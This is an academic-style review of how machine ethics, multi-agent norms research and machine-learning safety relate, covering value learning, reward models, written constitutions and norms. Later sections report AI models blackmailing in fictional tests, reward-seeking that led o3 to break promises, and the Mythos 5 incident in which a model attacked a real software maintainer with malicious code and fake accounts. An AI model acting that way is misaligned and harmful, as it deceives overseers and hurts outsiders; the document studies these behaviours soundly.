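By 2016 safety researchers had a technical proposal of their own for critics to examine. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark had suggested inverse reinforcement learning as a way for machines to acquire human values, partly because written rules seemed too rigid to cover many situations. In the cooperative game that Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed, the person and the robot both try to maximise

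$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step t, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the person wants, which the robot doesn't know. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches what the person does.

Unlike in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the person has a reason to teach. In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.48, the person slightly prefers staples.

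| Person makes | Value of these | Robot then makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.04 | 90 staples | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 51.00 |

Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, and the robot would conclude that staples were much better. By giving up 0.04 to show that the two items are nearly equally good, the person gains more than 3 overall. A robot that is unsure about θ also has a reason to ask questions and accept correction, because a person's objection is evidence about the goal they share.

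The design assumes that the person knows θ, acts fairly rationally and understands how the robot will interpret each action. The study of swapped photographs casts doubt on the first assumption. The game also includes only one person, and other people count only as far as that person cares about them.

### What behaviour leaves out

Several groups criticised the safety side. In *Robot Ethics*, Blake, Stahl and Fairweather called the analysis of "friendly AI" by MIRI (then the Singularity Institute) insufficient and proposed another approach. The most detailed objection to learning values from behaviour was *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017), from the laboratory of Matthias Scheutz, who led the US Navy's project on moral robots. It addressed Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's proposal, not the cooperative game in particular, but most of its arguments apply to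 both.

One criticism is that a program that learns from behaviour can learn from bad examples. Imagine an agent in a shop with a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to it. If it buys the trinket, it gains 30. If it steals the trinket, it gains 60 but loses 100 if caught. Ignoring a small penalty for time spent in the shop, stealing has the higher expected gain whenever the chance of being caught is below 30 per cent. An ordinary reinforcement learner will learn to steal under those conditions, and a program that infers its goals from this agent's behaviour will learn to steal too.

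Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that all machine learning has this problem. Designers can choose better teachers, as the Andersons did, but then they make the ethical judgement that the method was meant to learn. Treating learning as a cooperative game between a person and a robot doesn't solve the problem either. If the person wants free trinkets, a robot that learns this perfectly will help with the shoplifting, because the shopkeeper isn't a player. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does somewhat better, because people can mark theft as wrong even if they sometimes steal.

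Their main argument is that ethical judgement depends on things that behaviour doesn't reveal: intentions, reasons, norms and what someone would have done in other circumstances. One person may call a nurse for a patient in pain and another may hold the patient's hand, but both are following the norm of attending to someone who is suffering. People may also open a fire hydrant for different reasons, such as to fight a fire or to cool children in a heatwave, and during a drought either use may conflict with a ban on using water. A machine that has learned only the circumstances in which people open hydrants can't report which norm it is following, and nobody can directly correct its interpretation of that norm.

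This is a sound argument against relying on observation alone. Some safety researchers already agreed, and Arnold and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Nate Soares of MIRI that makes a similar point. Arnold and colleagues also doubt that reward functions can represent norms that depend on time. For example, a duty to deliver within two days of payment depends on when the buyer paid, which the present state of the world may not show. But designers can fix this by including the payment date in the state description, so the difficulty is practical rather than fundamental.

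Arnold and colleagues conclude that machines need a hybrid architecture that can represent norms explicitly, but their argument shows only that a machine needs some way to handle norms and reasons. A system that learns from people's explanations as well as their actions might acquire one without anybody writing the norms down. Language models now give fluent reasons when asked, but a fluent answer doesn't show that the stated reason determined the model's choice. The remaining advantage of explicit norms is that people can check whether it did.

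### Attempts to sort out the fields

Two position papers from 2025 try to clarify how the fields relate. Vishwanath and Slavkovik judge that neither machine ethics nor AI alignment is closer than the other to ensuring ethical behaviour. They argue that machine ethicists rarely implement a moral theory in full, and that alignment researchers who rely on consensus have to decide whose views to include and keep up as those views change. They suggest that each field could use the other's methods, for instance by adding logically defined norms to systems trained on people's preferences.

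They also argue that present-day AI is utilitarian by design, because training maximises a number. This confuses a method with a moral theory, since maximising a number is utilitarian only if the number measures everyone's wellbeing. A designer can equally reward a system for keeping promises, whatever the consequences. They accept that designers can add norms and constraints, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the technology itself is utilitarian.

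Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, draws more useful distinctions by asking three questions. Is the aim safety, ethics, legality or the user's intentions? Does alignment concern only the outcome, or also how the machine achieves it? And who judges success, an individual or a wider group? In one of Baum's examples, Peter asks his assistant program to book a table at his wife's favourite restaurant, and it gets the table by threatening the manager. Peter gets the outcome he wanted and may even approve of the method, but society wouldn't.

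The three questions can be used to classify the work of both communities. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning aims to satisfy one person's wishes. Montes and Sierra judged tax codes by the final state of a whole society. The proofs about Ethan cover how the program chooses a plan, not what happens afterwards.

Baum also argues that agreement about ethics wouldn't settle what machines should do. If everyone accepted a moral theory that required machines to help those in greatest need, a robot sent to do the Jones family's shopping would go and build wells for the world's poorest people instead. This would be ethical under the theory, but the Joneses would have no use for such a robot.

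Baum assigns machine ethics the special task of making agents act for the right reasons. Baum calls explicit moral reasoning a "necessary component" of ethical alignment for systems based on reinforcement learning, at least where they must cope with unfamiliar situations. The reason given is that training on rewards or selected data is fragile when something new happens. But explicit principles can be fragile too, as GenEth's contradictory advice about the swerving driver showed. Baum's conclusion also depends partly on a change of definition, since Baum first measures ethical behaviour by what a machine observably does and later requires suitable reasons as well.

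### Counting collaborations

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how far apart the AI safety and AI ethics research communities are. They collected 102,329 papers that appeared at 12 conference venues between 2020 and 2025, selected those that matched keywords for either field, and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labelled each paper and author as safety, ethics or mixed, according to which keywords matched, and then mapped which authors had written papers together.

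They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations took place within one camp. The map leaves out anyone with only one paper, and of the 4,564 people remaining, 2,328 (51 per cent) counted as mixed, so the camps have fewer exclusive members than the first figure suggests. They also measured the share of researcher pairs that a chain of at most five collaborations could connect. This was 23.6 per cent within safety, 16.9 per cent for pairs spanning the two camps, and 15.0 per cent within ethics. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other, which suggests that they are loosely connected among themselves as well as separate from safety.

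Roytburg and Miller's study can't measure the divide between symbolic and multi-agent research and machine-learning safety. They use "ethics" mostly to mean work on fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI. Their ethics keywords include "machine ethics", but they list "formal verification" under safety, which would class the Andersons' programs as ethics and Dennis and colleagues' proofs as safety. They cover four general AI and machine-learning conferences, five for language processing, and three for AI ethics or safety. They leave out AAMAS, KR, COMMA, JURIX and DEON, so they miss most research on norms and argumentation. They also leave out the Alignment Forum and laboratories' own reports.

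A suitable study would add those five conferences and the missing safety writing, and its coverage would begin no later than 2005, when the symposia on machine ethics and normative systems took place. It couldn't rely on keywords alone, because the two communities use different vocabularies. Researchers could instead begin with papers that specialists from each side had classified by hand.

They would need citation data as well as co-authorship data, since Arnold and colleagues could answer Russell's proposal in detail without writing a paper with him. Someone would have to read a sample of the citations to separate real engagement from passing mentions. The number of citations between the fields would mean little without a comparison, such as how often norms researchers cite game theorists or safety researchers cite other work on machine learning. Records of where people studied and worked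 could show whether careers like Ward's and MacDermott's are exceptions.

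## What machine-learning safety overlooked

Critics have made three main complaints about early machine-learning safety work. They argue that it assumed one machine serving one person, and so ignored conflicts between people. They also argue that it neglected the norms and institutions that keep order among many agents, and that it trained machines to behave well without giving them reasons to do so.

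### One person and one machine

The criticism that machine-learning safety overlooked conflicts between people applies well to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game with only one human player. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, noted that most technical discussion of alignment also focused on a single human.

A year earlier, Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) had given three reasons why a machine shouldn't simply serve the preferences that people's behaviour reveals. People sometimes want things that harm them. They also have preferences about other people's lives, including their sexuality. And people who have gone without for a long time learn to want less, so a machine that distributed help by preference could give least to those who needed it most.

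Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, concluded that the central problem is political, because designers need a fair way to choose principles. They could build on what people with different outlooks already accept, such as human rights, ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society, or combine people's actual views, for example by voting. None of these methods is ready to use. Rights against violence have wide support but don't determine which goals a machine should pursue, and a survey of 84 codes of AI ethics found agreement on words such as "fairness" but not on what they require.

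The best-known result in social choice theory is the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that, when there are three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy a short list of mild conditions. One condition is that the collective ranking of A and B should depend only on how people rank A against B.

The reward models used to train chatbots can break this condition. Suppose raters compare three answers, each pair equally often. Sixty per cent rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

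| Comparison | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 40% |
| A or C | 60% | 40% |
| B or C | 100% | 0% |

A majority of raters prefers A to each of the other answers. But the usual formula gives each answer a single score, and when every pair is compared equally often, it ranks the answers by the total share they win, which is 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. B therefore gets the highest score, though A would have come first if C had been left out. The model predicts that about 58 per cent of raters prefer B to A, when only 40 per cent do.

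Engineers who pool ratings have chosen a voting rule, whether or not they meant to. In 2024 Vincent Conitzer, Stuart Russell and ten colleagues argued that developers should use social choice theory to decide whose feedback to collect, in what form, and how to combine it. This is still useful despite Arrow's theorem, because although every method has some fault, people can choose which fault to accept.

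Safety researchers had paid some attention to disagreement between people. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal concerned the goals of humanity as a whole, and Russell's slides on value alignment mentioned differences between cultures. They could also reply that a machine that can't reliably serve one person won't reliably carry out a group's decision either, so the simpler problem should come first. Gabriel discusses a related idea, the "simple thesis", that researchers can solve the technical problem and load whatever values people choose later. But the training method may limit which values will fit. A system that maximises a reward suits theories that add up good outcomes better than it suits rights, which should hold even when breaking them would do more good. Alcaraz's taxi, which puts minimising expected violations ahead of reward, shows one way round this limit, but only in a very small world.

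*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the view that a machine should satisfy, as far as possible, the preferences of the person it serves, or the combined preferences if it serves many people. It proposes instead that a machine should meet standards suited to its social role, which the people affected would negotiate. For instance, an automated tutor would have to give its pupils honest marks even if they preferred flattery.

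In July 2026, *Constructive Alignment* pointed out that people form their preferences partly by using an AI system. A video service can satisfy its users by finding what they already like or by gradually teaching them to like whatever is cheapest to supply. Both approaches would score equally on a measure of satisfied preferences.

### What the contract leaves out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that aligning even one machine with one person depends on the rest of society. Dylan Hadfield-Menell had worked on the cooperative game, and Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist. They compare a reward function to an employment contract. Economists accept that contracts have gaps, because nobody can foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify everything. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons,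 so the paper describes errors in them as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield return to the robot that breaks a vase because its reward function mentions only moving boxes. A person whose contract mentions only boxes would walk round the vase, because human contracts also have implied terms. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A fixed rule about vases wouldn't be enough for the robot, because the vase's importance depends on the situation. It doesn't matter if the boxes hold equipment for badly injured patients, unless those patients consider the vase sacred and believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore wanted machines that could consult a community's norms as people do, rather than machines with those norms installed by designers. They conjectured that any robust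 solution to alignment would need this ability.

Economics also suggests that a more precise reward can produce worse results. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may be better. Likewise, engineers may need to reward a driverless car for speed less strongly than they could, because a strong reward would make it less considerate of other drivers.

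By 2018, two safety researchers had argued for outside norms. But they did not explain how a machine would find the relevant norm, or what should happen when two communities' norms conflict. Researchers who study norms had worked on such questions for years.

### Old problems in teams of language models

By 2025, developers were connecting language models into teams, where one model might plan a task and others carry out its parts. Several researchers in multi-agent systems complained that the developers were reinventing that field.

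Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, objects partly to the vocabulary. IBM illustrated "agentic AI" with a home energy system that coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, the lights and the appliances, which is an ordinary multi-agent system. Planners that hand tasks to "executors" are also familiar from older work. The problem goes beyond names, because developers are also repeating old mistakes. Agent researchers learned in the 1990s that programs from different makers can't cooperate without shared standards, and an international foundation began issuing some in 1996. Many of the new frameworks again couldn't easily communicate with one another.

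In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) looked for work in which agents act on their own schedules, as buyers and sellers do in a real market, rather than in a fixed order. They found 22 examples, whereas one list of papers on language-model teams has more than 1,400 entries. When agents don't take turns, one may send new data before another has finished with the last batch, a problem with well-known solutions. La Malfa and colleagues also examined more than 60 papers that mention "emergent" behaviour, which appears only when agents interact, and found that only a few defined a clear way to measure it.

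The teams also had practical problems. La Malfa and colleagues cite a survey that attributed 37 per cent of failures to poor coordination between agents. In a framework called Camel, one model was supposed to instruct and the other to assist, but they sometimes swapped roles or exchanged messages endlessly.

*Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) describes a subtler failure. Someone wants to avoid a visitor, so her software agent asks the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. Older agent languages have different message types for "tell me if you know" and "find out for me". A request in plain English can blur the two, so the host's agent may ask the visitor and explain who wants to know. In another of the paper's examples, an agent can't get an appointment with the right person, so it makes one with somebody else who is free. Other agents may act on such a mistake before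 the user notices, and someone then has to trace and undo the consequences.

Dignum and Dignum list ten concepts from multi-agent research. They judge that current language-model agents lack six of them, including norms, negotiation and reputation, and have only weak versions of the other four. They also warn against treating norms as simple constraints. For example, people accept that a man may speed when his partner is about to give birth, and such violations reveal the values behind a norm.

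These papers are good evidence that developers ignored earlier research, but weaker evidence that safety researchers did, since they are mostly different people. Some safety researchers were already studying groups of agents. In 2020, Allan Dafoe and colleagues, including specialists in multi-agent systems, published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*.

Developers can also reply that they don't need most of this theory, because a central program can direct the models and one good model may not need a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested the value of teams in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* by varying how agents coordinated while keeping the instructions, tools and computing budget the same. They conclude that the advantage of a team can disappear as models improve. This reply is strong when one company owns all the agents. But a buyer's agent and a seller's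 agent can't merge into one, however capable they become, because they serve different people.

For such cases, *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes to govern AI agents through explicit institutions. It borrows a grammar for describing institutions from Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people manage shared problems. In this grammar, "Sellers deliver within two days" describes a shared strategy. Changing "deliver" to "must deliver" adds an obligation, which makes the statement a norm. Adding "or else pay a fine" to the norm attaches a sanction, which makes it a rule. A "governance graph" stores such rules as data and applies them while the agents run.

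The proposal relies entirely on formal sanctions, because software has no guilt or shame to help enforce a norm. This makes the system easier to check, but it loses much of what, according to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, kept a human worker away from the vase. Formal sanctions cover only violations that somebody has described in advance.

### Principles in ordinary prose

The complaint about missing reasons was fair when safety researchers relied mainly on rewards and comparisons, but it is less fair now that AI companies write down how their models should behave and often explain why.

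In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, a training method in which a model revises its answers to fit written principles and then judges which of two answers fits them better. Much of Anthropic's January 2026 constitution gives reasons, and its short list of absolute prohibitions includes helping to make biological weapons. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. If a developer has restricted an assistant to cooking and a user asks about tax, the assistant should decline.

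A ranking like this resembles the order of priorities in BOID or the Jiminy adviser, but it affects behaviour in a different way.

| | Formal norm | Constitution or model specification |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A formula or a record with fixed parts | Prose, with reasons and examples |
| Conflicts | A program applies a stated procedure | The model has to judge how the priorities apply |
| Unforeseen cases | Need a new exception or a further procedure | The model may extend the stated reasons |
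| Route to behaviour | The program consults the norm before acting | Training adjusts the model's parameters to fit the text |
| What people can check | Whether the norm determined the choice | Mainly whether the behaviour fits the text |

A constitution improves on a reward model because anyone can read it and object to a sentence in it. But deleting that sentence won't change a model that has already learned from it, and a reader can't tell from the text whether the model learned what the sentence means.

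### Training on reasons

Tests in 2025 showed that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail people in fictional scenarios. In one, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied which kinds of training would prevent this behaviour, mostly using older Claude models.

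Researchers first generated about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model resists temptation and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them, but this had little effect. They then produced new answers by temporarily instructing Claude to take its ethical obligations seriously, and removed the instructions before training. The model still resisted in every example, but now it usually discussed its values as well. In a third set of examples, users described their own ethical dilemmas, and the model, which faced no temptation itself, gave them thoughtful advice based on the constitution.

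The table shows how often the trained models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Model resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Model resists and discusses its values | about 29 million | about 3% |
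| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Model advises users on their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases like the test. It also gave the best results on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour, which matters more because a model can learn to pass one kind of test without improving elsewhere. The quality of the advice was essential. Claude had rewritten each piece to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent.

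In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Few of these concerned blackmail, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In separate runs, the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The difference between 15 and 3 per cent supports Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz's 2017 argument that a learner can't get everything it needs from behaviour alone, but it doesn't prove that the reasons caused it. The temporary instructions also told Claude to oppose deception and respect established rules, so the new answers may have shown firmer commitments as well as better explanations. The team ruled out the number of examples as the cause, because the results were similar when every set had 8,000.

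The results also don't show that the trained model acts for the reasons it gives. Kutasov and colleagues judged success by behaviour, and found that a model could describe "Claude's" beliefs differently from its own. They say that their tests cover a limited set of situations and can't rule out harmful behaviour in others. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to which Anthropic applied the newer methods. The advice experiment is therefore evidence that broad improvement is possible, but weaker evidence that companies can count on it.

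### Knowing a norm and following it

Defenders of learned models can argue that these models have solved a problem that nobody could solve by writing rules by hand. A current language model can usually identify what matters in a description of the boxes, the vase and the injured patients, although nobody gave it a rule about vases. Botti accepts that models that can interpret almost any instruction and break it into steps are a major advance over older agents with a fixed library of plans.

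One of Dignum and Dignum's own examples supports this defence. They complain that ChatGPT refused to joke about fat people but joked about tall people, and see this as a sign that its rules work only in a limited way. But many people would draw the same line, since fat people face far more contempt. A designer who wrote only "do not joke about people's bodies" would have missed the distinction.

A better objection to relying on learned norms is that training data comes mainly from Western societies, so a model may apply Western expectations where they don't belong. Another objection is that justified violations are too rare and varied to learn from data. This is less convincing, because people write about exceptions when they are unusual, such as speeding to reach a maternity ward.

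Still, a model can know a norm and break it. In a sample of reasoning that Kutasov and colleagues published, a model recognised that using Kyle's affair as leverage could count as blackmail, called this "an ethical gray area", and decided to do it anyway. More knowledge of norms wouldn't have helped, but a separate program that blocked threats might have. This is the advantage of keeping a rule outside the agent. But that program would have to recognise a threat in an ordinary email, and the best tool for that is another language model.

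### Borrowed ideas and rediscovered ones

Citations and careers suggest that safety researchers and developers borrowed less from multi-agent research than the similarities between the two fields imply. They are better evidence of borrowing than similar ideas, which don't prove that one community learned from the other.

| Later idea | Similar earlier work | Where the later idea came from |
|---|---|---|
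| Social choice for human feedback | Research on voting among agents | Borrowed, partly through Conitzer, who had worked in both fields |
| Fair principles for alignment, in Gabriel | Machine ethics and norms research | Political philosophy, with some citations of machine ethics but none of normative multi-agent systems |
| Outside norms that fill gaps in rewards, in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield | Norms and electronic institutions | Economics and law |
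| Standards for social roles, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* | Roles in electronic institutions | Mainly philosophy |
| Sanctions stored as data, in *Institutional AI* | Norm records that include punishments | Crawford and Ostrom's study of human institutions |
| Constitutional AI | Programs with explicit ethical principles | Mainly an effort to train models with less human feedback |

It is harder to tell whether developers of language-model teams overlooked earlier research. In the May AAMAS keynote *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, Wooldridge (2026) said that these teams had given "new life to our old dream" of expert programs that solve problems together. Wooldridge's example was DeepMind's co-Scientist, which has the structure that researchers envisaged decades ago, but the similarity doesn't show whether its designers had read that research. La Malfa and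 colleagues report that large companies' frameworks cite only machine-learning research, which suggests that many developers reinvented the old designs.

Some multi-agent researchers have started to make their case to machine-learning researchers. La Malfa and colleagues, including Wooldridge and two directors of the London doctoral centre, Luck and Black, published theirs at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Dignum and Dignum partly blame the years of neglect on their own community, which they say "failed to communicate and leverage their own work".

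## What symbolic and multi-agent research overlooked

Poor communication explains only some of this neglect. Safety researchers would have found little in the papers on norms about how a trained machine comes to have goals, or whether it acts on the ethical judgements it gives. Most of the papers also relied on people to describe the world in the symbols that the rules use, and tested the rules on very small problems. Each of these criticisms is fair to only some of the work.

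### Goals written down

Safety researchers can object that symbolic AI assumed that people could write down a machine's goals and that the machine would then have those goals. Specification gaming shows how easily people write down the wrong goals.

The classic example is a boat in the computer game Coast Runners, which OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) made famous. As DeepMind (2020) explains, the designers wanted the boat to finish the race as quickly as possible, but to make learning easier, they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. The boat learned to circle, hitting the same blocks repeatedly, because this earned more of the stated reward than racing did.

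In this case there is a known remedy. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that extra rewards along the way never change which behaviour is best if they have the form

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where s and s′ are the states before and after a step, γ is the discount on later rewards, and Φ rates how promising a state is. For the boat, Φ could be the share of the course it has completed. If we ignore the discount, a boat that circles back to where it started loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out, so circling earns nothing. But the remedy only stops the extra rewards from distorting the main goal. If the main goal is wrong, the machine will still pursue it.

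Writing goals as norms or values doesn't prevent specification gaming either. Montes and Sierra's search found a tax code that punished evaders by trapping everyone in the poorest fifth, and Alcaraz's taxi waited until evening so that it could speed legally. Early symbolic programs seldom had this problem because they chose from a few options listed by people. The problem arises when a program searches a large space for the best way to satisfy a specification, whether that is a reward function or a norm.

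### Goals acquired in training

A machine can also learn the wrong goal when its designers specified the right one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. The reward was correct, but nothing in training distinguished the two goals.

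Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied a more worrying substitute goal. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards determine its behavior. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that cares about the developers' wishes, so observing a model's behavior isn't enough to tell which kind it is.

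In one experiment, researchers tried to change a model's beliefs by training two copies of it on different sets of invented news articles, memos and other documents. One set describes a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. The documents describe only what each party wants, never how a model behaves, so they contain no behaviour for the model to imitate. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish.

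The models were an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. In one transcript, chosen as an illustration, the late version recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then considered how graders usually score its work, made the promise and broke it. The model could repeat the developers' written wishes, but satisfying them wasn't its goal.

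The method seems to measure what it should. Højmark and colleagues tried it on three models they had trained to please a grader, users or leadership, and it usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, though less reliably for the model trained to please users. They also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over o3's training, the grader's preferences gained influence, while behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. But the increase was clear on only two of their four main coding tests and uncertain on the other two. The results show that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but they don't show how strong it is in the models OpenAI releases after safety training.

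The assumption that a machine has the goals people write for it is true mainly of hand-written agents, which can't do most of what people now want from AI. Ethan, the program for unmanned aircraft, always uses its written ranking of principles to choose a plan, and no other part of the program makes that choice, so it does act on the ranking. Researchers who studied normative agents didn't assume that an agent would adopt a written norm as a goal, since their agents could reject norms. But they took the agent's other goals as given, and didn't ask how it might acquire one that nobody had chosen.

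### Judging an action and refraining from it

Machine ethicists often tested programs by comparing their verdicts with people's, as the Andersons did with GenEth. Zhong and colleagues describe later tests of the same kind for trained models. The ETHICS dataset, for example, contains everyday scenarios in which the right choice is clear. Delphi, a 2021 model, answered moral questions in ordinary language, and its developers compared its answers with those of people they recruited online. These tests measure judgement, and they are evidence about conduct only if the process that produces the verdict also controls the action.

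What holds in Ethan may not hold in a trained model. In July 2026 AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

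Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this case in simulation. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. They took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 details indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let Mythos 5 carry on or asked it about the situation. With about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet when it carried on, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

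This differs from knowingly doing something wrong. While working on the task, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for stating that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this a likely case of "motivated reasoning". Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Asking a model for its verdict makes it consider a question that it may never consider while it works, so its answer can be a poor guide to what it will do.

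Mythos 5 was one of several such models. Six of the seven that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But the size of the gap between what the models said and did depends on the question. When they were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three clearly acted against their answers.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave when it didn't go through with an attack.

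| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
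| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is better conduct, because the newer models also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The zero for GPT-5.5 isn't very reassuring either, because it mostly cited difficulty rather than principle as what stopped it.

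Multi-agent researchers have a strong reply to the charge that they confused judgement with conduct. Those who worked on open systems assumed they couldn't trust the agents, so they didn't rely on the agents' judgement. In a Barcelona fish auction, the governor blocks an improper bid whatever the bidder believes about it, an approach called regimentation. AISI reached the same conclusion after the incident. It wrote that test environments must prevent harm from models "regardless of whether they behave as expected", and it no longer leaves internet access on by default. A written instruction not to attack failed in 3 of 25 samples, whereas a network with no outside connection would have protected the maintainer whatever the model had concluded about him.

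This reply is weaker for systems that have to stay open. The maintainer of a public software project can't shut out strangers, so he or she has to review their work and rely on what other people say about it. The fake accounts were an attack on the second of these safeguards. They would also have made excluding the model a weak punishment, because it could return under another name. Its operators were easier to influence. AISI changed its testing after the incident, which fits Bench-Capon and Modgil's view that sanctions work through the people behind an agent.

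### Turning the world into symbols

A rule against attacking outsiders is useless until something decides who counts as an outsider. In the notation of deontic logic, the rule that Mythos 5 needed is roughly

$$\mathrm{real}(x)\wedge\neg\,\mathrm{inscope}(x)\rightarrow O\,\neg\,\mathrm{attack}(x)$$

which means that if x is real and not part of the exercise, there is an obligation not to attack x. A program that applied this rule flawlessly would still have allowed the attack if the information it received was that the maintainer was simulated.

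In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, which is how the symbols in a program come to be about things in the world. Engineers face a practical version of it when they build a system that has to decide which of its symbols apply to a camera image or a page of text. The symbol "combatant" is hard to apply because it depends on what people are doing and intend to do, as well as on how they look.

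Symbolic researchers mostly had people interpret situations for the machine or assumed that it could already do so. An ethicist scored the duties in MedEthEx's training cases, and Arkin assumed that his military robot could recognise civilians. Zhong and colleagues note that a 2006 list of challenges included the difficulty of connecting abstract ethical rules to specific situations, and say that many of these challenges persist. In one system from their overview, for example, detecting that someone has fallen activates a "feeling" of concern, which leads the machine to call for help. Linking concern to the call is simple, but it is much harder to tell a person who has fallen from one who is exercising on the floor.

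Language models have made much of the translation from text easy, because nobody has to list in advance the ways people might describe a situation. Delphi was an early example, although its critics found that small changes in a question's wording could change its answer. By 2026 this kind of work was routine. For instance, when Højmark and colleagues prepared their invented documents, they had a language model break long descriptions into separate facts.

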